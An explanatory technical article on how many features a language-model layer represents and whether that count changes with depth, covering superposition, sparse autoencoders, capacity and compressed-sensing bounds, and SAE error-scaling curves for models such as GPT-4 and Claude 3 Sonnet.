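# Estimating how many features a neural network layer represents, and whether the number changes with depth

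## Features, layers and sparse dictionaries

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, and the length of that list is the layer's width, $n$. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, produce one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one).

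To work out what these numbers represent, many interpretability researchers describe an activation vector as a sum of features, which are properties of the input that the layer encodes, such as "this is French" or "this is about dogs". Only a few features are active on any one token, but the total number of features, $M$, could be far larger than $n$. Nobody knows what $M$ is, and much of the confusion about it comes from people counting different things.

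### Where to measure

Most of the measurements come from transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the token's original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a feature found at layer 20 may have been added at layer 3.

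Researchers usually take activation vectors from one of three places. The residual stream holds the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, and its width is the same at every depth, which makes it the natural choice for comparing layers. MLP activations are the outputs of the neurons inside one MLP, which typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Attention outputs hold information that the attention layer has moved from elsewhere in the text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found features in attention outputs for nearby context, distant context and induction, which is the continuation of a pattern that occurred earlier in the text (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

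"The features of layer 12" is therefore ambiguous. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) collected activations at three sites on every layer of two Gemma 2 models: the attention head outputs, the output that the MLP adds to the stream, and the stream after the MLP. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had instead studied the neurons inside the MLP of a one-layer model. When Lieberum and colleagues swapped reconstructions into the running model, reconstructions of the stream hurt its predictions more than reconstructions of MLP or attention outputs did, at roughly the same relative error. They guess that a single sublayer contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the whole stream.

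### Features as directions

Neurons are a poor unit for counting features. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Single coordinates of the residual stream mean even less, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and get a network with identical behaviour.

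In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, while acknowledging that it is slightly circular. The number of features depends heavily on the definition. The first allows an unlimited number, since even "cat plus car" qualifies. The second excludes properties that people do not yet understand, and the third depends on how a network that nobody has trained would behave.

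Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, start from the broadest definition, a function that assigns a number to each text, and narrow it by asking how the layer holds that number. The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which treats each feature as one direction in activation space:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is that feature's value on the current input. Most of the values are zero, and $k$ is the number of nonzero values. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

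A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. If the number of features $M$ exceeds $n$, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up traces of others. This arrangement is called superposition, and it works because features are rarely active together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes about the smallest possible case, a layer that stores two features in a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. If only one is active, the sign identifies it. If both are active, they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is active. When each feature is active independently 1% of the time, both are active on one input in ten thousand, and a readout that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout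 never recovers more than half, however rare the features are, so whether this layer counts as having two features depends on the readout.

The number of features a layer represents also depends on the data. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

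### The sparse autoencoder

In a toy model the researcher can look up the directions. In a real network they are unknown, and the standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

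The vector $z$ has $D$ entries, where $D$ is the dictionary size and is usually much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these entries to zero. Each entry is a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish what the SAE learned from whatever features the network really has. Older papers use "feature" for both, so when a headline mentions millions of features, it usually means latents.

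Training balances accuracy against sparsity. In the original recipe the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. That penalty also shrinks the values of the latents that should be on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid it with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and zeroes the rest. The JumpReLU version in *Gemma Scope* gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly.

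A small example with $n = 3$, $D = 4$ and $k = 2$ shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be $x = (2, 3.8, 3.4)$, and let the four latents have directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0, 0). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions and no biases. It takes the dot product of each direction with $x$, which gives 2, 5, 1 and −2. TopK keeps the two largest values, 5 and 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4). This differs from $x$ by (0, 0.8, −0.6), which has squared length 1, while $x$ has squared length 30. The normalised reconstruction error is therefore 1/30, or about 3%. With $k = 3$, the error would be zero.

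In practice, researchers average this error over many tokens and divide it by the error from always guessing the mean activation, which gives the same result when the mean is zero. They report this ratio alongside L0, the average number of active latents per token (2 in the example). They also report dead latents, commonly defined as those that don't activate in 10 million tokens.

None of these measurements proves that a latent is a feature. An SAE can't distinguish two features that always occur together from a single feature, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so reconstruction alone can't identify a single correct set of directions. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, without discovering any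 structure.

### Five things the number can mean

Suppose a residual stream of width 3 represents five kinds of text, at most one of which applies to any token. French points along (1, 0, 0), Korean along (−1, 0, 0), computer code along (0, 1, 0), recipes along (0, −1, 0) and legal contracts along (0, 0, 1). A feature's value is the dot product of its direction and the activation, as before, or zero if that product is negative.

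This layer could store six features, since the direction (0, 0, −1) is still free. Any seventh direction would give a false reading when one of the others was active. If slight false readings are allowed, the capacity is larger, and in wide layers it is enormously larger.

All five features can be read out, because the rule recovers each one exactly. Without the step that removes negative values, only the contracts feature can be read exactly. The other four sit in opposite pairs, and a linear readout mixes each with its partner. For this reason, Garg and colleagues treat linear storage and linear readability as separate hypotheses. They prove that the second requires a wider layer when several features are active at once.

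Suppose earlier layers had already written features for French, Korean and code into the stream, and this layer's MLP computed two new ones, for recipes and contracts. An SAE on the stream can't distinguish the two new features from the three inherited ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with skip transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. A separate linear path absorbs whatever the MLP merely carries through, so the latents can account for new structure. Width also seems to limit how many features a layer can compute more than how many it can store. Shi and colleagues review a result that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network able to compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

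Suppose further that deleting code and recipes from the stream changes none of the model's predictions. Later layers then use only three of the five features. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) would find all five but would not show which ones the model uses. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change a feature and check whether the output changes. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their SAEs on the model's final predictions as well as on reconstruction, to favour latents that affect those predictions.

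Finally, someone trains an SAE with $D = 8$ on this layer. Five latents match the five features and three are dead. The dictionary has eight latents because the researcher chose that size. Dictionary size is also a choice in real releases. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the SAEs for the 4,096-wide Qwen3-8B have 64K latents at every one of its 36 layers, so counting latents can't reveal any difference between layers. Counts based on how an SAE's latents behave have some of the same problem. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes such a count, but cautions that a different initialisation or training procedure may give a different number for the same network. It presents the measure as a proxy for representational complexity, not a literal feature count.

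### Why the number matters

An SAE that gives every feature its own latent needs $D$ to be at least $M$. Building one is a big engineering job if $M$ is a few million, and a complete inventory of even one layer may be infeasible if $M$ is many billions. Completeness matters particularly for safety, because a partial list can show that a network has a feature for deception but can't show that it lacks one.

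Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made the best-known large-scale attempt to list a layer's features, but their list is incomplete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%, which leaves roughly 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary.

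That rise is more likely due to the training method than to the layer running out of features. Gao and colleagues, who changed the training to keep latents alive, had only 7% dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues didn't estimate the total number of features, but thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They expected that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model had, and they weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal. Broad coverage takes a lot of compute even when it is incomplete. The first *Gemma Scope* release, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents in total, used more than a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3.

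### The depth question

$M$ might grow or shrink with depth. Later layers might hold more features because the residual stream accumulates information, but the last layers might hold fewer because they have to predict the next token. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because it should contain many features without being specialised for next-token prediction, and Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of their model because they expected abstract features there. Both are sensible guesses, but neither is based on a count of features.

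SAE measurements vary with depth, but not in a consistent direction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses *Gemma Scope* dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on a 26-layer model, choosing the one with L0 closest to 100 at each layer. On its task prompts, the share of variance left unexplained ranges from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports something closer to the reverse for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where an SAE at layer 8 ends training with a higher loss than SAEs at layers 16 and 24. The two papers use different models, prompts and layers. Raw loss also depends on the size of the activations, which Lieberum and colleagues note can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

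A layer that is clearly and consistently harder to reconstruct than another with the same $D$ and $k$ might represent more features. It might also represent the same number with more of them active at once, or contain structure that no sparse sum of directions captures.

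## How many features a layer of a given width can hold

In theory, a layer of width $n$ can hold anywhere from $n$ features to a number exponential in $n$, depending on how sparse the features are, what kind of readout recovers them, and whether occasional errors matter. We can't determine from theory how many features a real layer has.

### Two features in one dimension

A short calculation gives the recovery rates stated earlier for two features stored in one number. The layer stores $x = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the mean.

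The ReLU decoder returns $\max(x, 0)$ for the first feature and $\max(-x, 0)$ for the second. It fails only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, and then it misses each of them by 1. A feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.999 at $p = 0.001$.

For a linear decoder, the best possible $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $x$. Their covariance is $p(1-p)$, but $x$ has variance $2p(1-p)$ because both features contribute to it. The squared correlation is therefore

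$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p) \cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and $p$ cancels. Making the features rarer shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor, so a linear decoder gains nothing. The cap of one half is a special case of a bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues: if $M$ features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average $R^2$ of any linear readout is at most $n/M$.

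Even a better decoder can't always recover the features, though. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, a ReLU decoder recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when none is active. No decoder can tell those two inputs apart, so this layer holds three features only if they are never all active at once.

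### What trained toy models store

These arrangements are hand-built. To see which ones training finds, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze $M$ feature values into $n$ dimensions and rebuild them:

$$\hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

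$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

The left-hand sum favors storing features at full length, and the right-hand sum penalizes overlaps between them. The linear network never does better by storing more than $n$ features. With the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the spurious negative output to zero. A negative bias can also remove the effect of small positive overlaps, so storing extra features becomes worthwhile once they are rare enough.

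In one experiment, the network had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell from 1 to 1/2, stayed there over a wide range of sparsity while the features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and then fell further. At a given sparsity, the number of stored features grew in proportion to $n$, much more slowly than the exponential limits below.

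Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved that overlapping directions help in a close variant of this model, with equally important features and an odd power such as $t^3$ in place of the ReLU. They measured improvement as the reduction in loss compared with always guessing zero. With a linear network, or with directions that don't overlap, the best improvement is of order $pn$. With overlapping directions and the cubic function, it is of order $pn^3$ if there are more than $n^3$ features and each is active less than about once in $n^3$ inputs.

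Correlations between features also affect how many a layer represents. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network six features in three pairs, where the two features in each pair always turned on together. When the pairs were rarely active, the network stored the features in six directions that formed a hexagon. When each pair was active more than about a quarter of the time, the network merged each pair into one direction, leaving three directions.

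### Feature capacity

How much of the space does one feature take up? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(d_i \cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if it is at right angles to all the others, 1/2 if it is one of a pair pointing in opposite directions, 2/5 if it is one of five arranged as a regular pentagon, and 0 if the network does not represent it. The capacities add up to at most $n$, the width of the layer.

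The proof is short. Let $G$ be the $M \times M$ table of dot products, $G_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$, which has rank at most $n$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that the rows of $G$ span, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Row $i$ of $G$ lies in that space, so $G_{ii}$ equals the dot product of row $i$ with $P e_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

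$$G_{ii}^2 \le P_{ii} \sum_j G_{ij}^2$$

which means that $C_i \le P_{ii}$. The diagonal of a projection sums to its rank, so the capacities sum to at most $n$.

This doesn't limit $M$, since a million features can share 2,304 dimensions with an average capacity of up to 0.0023 each. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, $C_i$ is the squared correlation between a feature and a linear readout along its own direction, so it is 1/2 for each feature in the opposite pair, even though a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

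Scherlis and colleagues also worked out when features should share dimensions in a model with quadratic activations. This depends on their kurtosis, which for a zero-mean feature is the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, as it is for a normal distribution, the best network gives each feature a full dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. Rare features have high kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability $p$ and uniformly distributed around zero when active has a kurtosis of $9/(5p)$. At $p = 0.01$, such a feature shares dimensions if its importance is below the level needed for a full dimension but above about 1/90 of that level. The network doesn't represent features less important than that.

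### How far apart the directions can be

Once $M$ exceeds $n$, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the minimum. Take $M$ directions of length 1. The diagonal of $G$ is all ones, so its eigenvalues sum to $M$, and at most $n$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$\sum_{i,j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 \ge \frac{M^2}{n}$$

Subtracting the $M$ diagonal entries and dividing by the $M(M-1)$ remaining ones bounds the average squared overlap. The largest overlap is at least the square root of this average:

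$$\max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n(M-1)}}$$

Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that *Gemma Scope* covers, has a residual stream of width 2,304. For that width, the Welch lower bound on the worst overlap is 0.019 with 16,384 features and 0.021 with a million. It never exceeds $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is also about 0.021. Because the bound changes so little as features are added, it is little help in estimating how many there are.

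What does limit the number of directions is a ceiling on overlap, and even then the number can be exponential in $n$. Garg and colleagues show this with random directions whose coordinates are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-n\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so a set with no bad pair must exist whenever

$$M < e^{n\mu^2/4}$$

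For $n = 2304$, this guarantees about ten billion directions with overlaps of at most 0.2. At 0.1 it guarantees only about 320, fewer than the 2,304 orthogonal directions that fit. The argument is conservative, but it shows how strongly the number of directions depends on the overlap allowed.

### Recovering many features at once

Small overlaps between pairs of features don't guarantee that a readout can recover $k$ features active together, because the interference adds up. How large $k$ can be before interference prevents recovery depends on the readout.

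The most generous classical result comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. For suitably chosen directions, a width of

$$n = O\!\left(k \log \frac{M}{k}\right)$$

is enough to recover every combination of $k$ active features exactly. The big O hides a constant. This rate is natural, since merely specifying which $k$ of $M$ features are active takes roughly $k \log(M/k)$ bits. The decoder considers all the feature vectors that would produce the observed activation and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. It needs to know the directions in advance (finding them from activations alone is a separate problem, which a later section takes up), and it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. A neuron in the next layer just takes a dot product and applies a simple nonlinearity.

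Garg and colleagues therefore asked what happens when each feature has one fixed readout vector $r_i$. Its reading is

$$r_i \cdot x = f_i\,(r_i \cdot d_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(r_i \cdot d_j)$$

and they require it to be within $\varepsilon$ of $f_i$ for every feature and every input with at most $k$ active features, all between −1 and 1. If every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, the total interference stays below $\varepsilon$. Random directions achieve this with a width of $O(k^2 \log M)$ for fixed $\varepsilon$, so $M$ can still be exponential in $n$, but $k$ now enters as a square.

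They also proved that no cleverer choice of directions and readouts does much better. The width must be at least

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{M}{k}\right)$$

where the omega hides a constant, as the O does. The proof starts from a theorem that a matrix close to the identity must have high rank. The table of readings $r_i \cdot d_j$ has rank at most $n$. If $n$ is too small, any group of about $M/4k$ features must therefore contain a pair with a reading above $\varepsilon/k$. A result from graph theory turns these scattered pairs into a single readout with at least $2k$ such interferers. At least $k$ of them push in the same direction, and an input that activates those $k$ produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

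For on/off features, essentially the same lower bound holds even if the readout adds a bias and a ReLU. The ReLU mattered in the two-feature example because the decoder was allowed to fail when both features were active, which was rare. The theorem allows no failures, however rare the combination.

Typical inputs produce much less interference than the worst ones. With random directions in $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is about $1/n$, so 50 active features of size 1 produce interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50/2304} \approx 0.15$. If a readout reports a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and the interference is normally distributed, each inactive feature has roughly a 1 in 2,900 chance of being falsely reported. The readout is noisy but still useful, with five or six false reports per token for 16,384 features and about 340 for a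 million.

The same readout scores poorly on $R^2$. With a million features, the average $R^2$ is at most $n/M$, or 0.23%. Each feature is almost always zero, so its variance is tiny, and even a little noise on every token has far more variance. The two criteria therefore give very different counts of "linearly readable" features.

### Finite precision

So far the activations have been exact real numbers. A single such number could encode any amount of information in its digits, so a limit that holds for every decoder has to depend on precision. Suppose that each coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$, and that rounding or noise hides differences smaller than $\delta$. Shi and colleagues point out that the layer then has at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^n$ distinguishable states, or $n \log_2(1 + 2R/\delta)$ bits.

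At one bit per coordinate, a layer of width 2,304 holds 2,304 bits, enough to specify which 50 on/off features are active out of about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. At eight bits per coordinate, the maximum number of features rises to about $10^{112}$. Features with graded values would each need more bits, but precision is still unlikely to be what limits how many features the layer can hold unless the usable signal is very coarse.

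### Storing features and computing them

A layer can only store a feature if some computation produced it. Elhage and colleagues showed that computation in superposition is possible by training a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features. The network shared neurons between features once they were rare enough. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies the limits of such computation. It considers networks whose inputs are on/off features and whose outputs are $M'$ new features, each the AND of two inputs (active only when both are).

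Their lower bound comes from counting. The network's parameters have to specify which ANDs to compute and in what order, and this takes on the order of $M' \log M'$ bits. A fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, provides on the order of $n^2$ bits. So the network needs at least $\Omega(\sqrt{M' \log M'})$ neurons, or equivalently

$$M' = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right)$$

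With the constant set to 1, that is about 690,000 features for $n = 2304$. Storage alone allows exponentially many.

They also give a construction that comes close to the bound, with $O(\sqrt{M'} \log M')$ neurons. In its simplest form, the construction assigns each output a random subset of neurons and sends both of the output's inputs to that subset. Each neuron adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if both are active. Averaging over the subset reduces the noise from other outputs that share some of its neurons.

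The lower bound has several conditions:

- One architecture must be able to compute any task in the family, with the parameters selecting the task. A network built for one particular task may need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues review a network that makes all $M(M-1)/2$ pairwise ANDs of $M$ features readable with a width of only about $\sqrt{M}$, ignoring logarithms.
- The order of the outputs matters. If it doesn't, the bound that Adler and Shavit can prove is weaker.
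- The number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed.

The construction also assumes that at most two inputs are active. For $k$ active inputs, the resources it needs grow by a factor that includes $2^k$. At $k = 50$, $2^k$ is about $10^{15}$, so the construction isn't realistic for a language model.

There is some evidence that training finds similar mechanisms. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found the same kind of shared code in small networks trained on logical formulas (*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, 2025). Accuracy broke down once the formulas were too large for the codes to fit. The training objective also affects how many functions a network computes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 neurons was trained to compute 100 simple functions. With squared error, it computed only half of them. With losses that penalised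 large errors more heavily, it spread its neurons over all 100.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from the gap between storage and computation that models are under strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible. If so, computation rather than storage may limit how many features a layer represents. The bound on computation applies to a fixed number of layers. If every layer added new features to the residual stream and none removed any, $M$ could grow roughly in proportion to depth without approaching the storage limit.

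### What the formulas give for 2,304 dimensions

The table gives the formulas' values of $M$ for a real layer with $n = 2304$ at several values of $k$, using natural logarithms and setting every hidden constant to 1. These values are only illustrative because the true constants aren't 1.

| Active features, $k$ | $M$ from $n = k \log(M/k)$, compressed sensing | $M$ from $n = k^2 \log M$, linear readout |
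|---|---|---|
| 10 | about $10^{101}$ | about 10 billion |
| 20 | about $2 \times 10^{51}$ | about 320 |
| 50 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ | about 2 |
| 100 | about $10^{12}$ | about 1 |
| 200 | about 20 million | about 1 |

At $k = 50$, one formula gives $5 \times 10^{21}$ features and the other gives two. Neither is a believable estimate. Two is too low because a layer with 2,304 dimensions can hold 2,304 features on separate axes, and a linear readout recovers them all exactly. The figure means only that the random construction guarantees nothing useful at this width. The lower bound for linear readouts doesn't give a better estimate, because for $k = 50$ and an error tolerance below one half, the theorem of Garg and colleagues applies only when $M$ is above 2.5 million. The figure of $5 \times 10^{21}$ is too high because it is more than any decoder could distinguish in a layer with one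 usable bit per coordinate.

These formulas give limits on how many features a layer can hold, assuming a particular decoder and kind of input. They can't tell us how many features the layer learned in training, and are consistent with anything from a few thousand to more than anyone could list.

Since $n$ is the same throughout the residual stream, the storage limits can differ with depth only through $k$, the statistics of the features, the precision of the activations or the readout. All of these could plausibly change. Elhage and colleagues note that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have a larger share of neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and suggest that high-level features are rarer and so easier to pack together. The limits are most sensitive to $k$. In the compressed-sensing column, going from 50 to 100 active features lowers the limit by a factor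 of about five billion, so two layers could have very different capacities while holding the same number of features. A later section compares the measured counterpart of $k$ in sparse autoencoders across layers.

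## What error curves show as the dictionary grows

A dictionary with fewer latents than a layer has features must leave some features out, which causes reconstruction error. Adding latents should reduce that error until every feature has its own latent, after which the error should stop falling. On this reasoning, a researcher could train larger and larger SAEs on one layer, plot error against dictionary size, and take $M$ to be the size at which the curve goes flat.

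The best-known error curve, for one layer of GPT-4, was still falling over the range of the published fit. Researchers therefore have only a slope and an extrapolated end point, and estimating the number of features from either requires several more assumptions.

### The curve for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes to convergence on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They fitted one formula to all the errors. In the compact form used by Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, it is

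$$L(D,k) = A(k)\,D^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $L$ is the normalised reconstruction error, $\alpha(k)$ is the width exponent, which sets how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows, and $B(k)$ is the error floor, the part that remains however large the dictionary becomes. The fitted constants give

$$A(k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

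At $k = 50$, the width exponent is 0.181 and the floor is about 0.19. With an exponent this small, doubling the dictionary removes only 12% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes a dictionary about 46 times larger. The formula gives a total error of 0.48 for 16,384 latents, 0.33 for a million and, if it still holds at that size, 0.23 for a billion.

The fit applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $n$. It also excludes the largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, because Gao and colleagues didn't have the compute to train it to convergence.

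The floor surprised them because an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything, which would bring the true error to zero, but the fit was much worse without a floor. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones are close to noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error still fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, which have a similar number of dimensions. With an exponent of 0.04, making the dictionary a thousand times larger removes only a quarter of the error, so the error from a noisy component would look much like a floor over any practical range of sizes. The experiment also shows that error can fall steadily as the dictionary grows even when there are no features to find.

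### Why the error might follow a power law

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive a power law from a simple model in which each feature is one direction, at right angles to all the others, and has a value of either 1 or 0. Feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, with features numbered from most to least common.

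If feature $i$ has no latent, the SAE makes a squared error of 1 every time the feature is active, which costs $p_i$ on average. One latent removes that error, and a second latent for the same feature gains nothing. The best use of $D$ latents is therefore to cover the $D$ most common features, which leaves an error of

$$E(D) = \sum_{i > D} p_i$$

Now suppose that frequency falls with rank as $p_i = c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $c$ is a constant. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

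$$E(D) \approx \int_D^{\infty} c\,x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx = \frac{c}{\alpha}\,D^{-\alpha}$$

In this model, the width exponent measures how quickly features become rarer. It gives no information about $M$, because the integral is taken over an infinite list of features.

If the list ends at $M$, so does the integral:

$$E(D) \approx \frac{c}{\alpha}\left(D^{-\alpha} - M^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The error is now below the pure power law by a fraction $(D/M)^{\alpha}$. If, for illustration, $\alpha = 0.5$ and the layer has a million features, the error is 10% below the power law at $D = 10^4$, 32% below at $D = 10^5$, and zero at $D = 10^6$. On logarithmic axes, the curve bends down as the dictionary runs out of features, and its slope steepens from 0.5 to 0.56 at ten thousand latents and 0.73 at a hundred thousand. A positive error floor flattens the curve instead. GPT-4's curve flattens, so its shape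 gives no sign that the dictionaries were running out of features.

Taken literally, the model allows at most $n$ features, so it can only approximate a layer with superposition. Michaud and colleagues accept this strong simplification to make the mathematics easier.

### Which concepts get a latent

Good evidence supports the prediction that SAEs learn features in order of frequency. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents. To test whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model a prompt naming the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether any of the explanations described that concept specifically.

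Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues also checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, or a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They concluded that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

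This result also gives a rough estimate of $\alpha$. In the frequency-ordered model, the rarest feature with a latent has frequency $p_D$, which is proportional to $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The number of live latents grew 11-fold between the smallest and largest dictionaries, so the threshold frequency should fall 11-fold if $\alpha$ is 0, or 39-fold if it is 0.5. The overlapping curves suggest a value near 0, which is Zipf's law (the item ranked $i$ is about $1/i$ times as common as the top one). Templeton and colleagues also mention Zipf's law, as a speculation. If $\alpha$ is exactly 0, the remaining error is proportional to $\ln(M/D)$, which isn't a power law. I wouldn't rely on this estimate, because it treats word counts as feature frequencies and assumes that four lists of nouns are typical of everything the layer represents.

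In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah guesses that there are at least a hundred times more features than the 13 million he counts in the largest dictionary, which would be over a billion. He bases this on the dictionary's latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and he guesses that each neighbourhood has a hundred or more such places.

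The argument assumes that each thing the model knows about has its own direction in the activations, but it may not need one. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A borough without its own latent could be represented in the same way, so the lack of a latent doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary is missing a feature.

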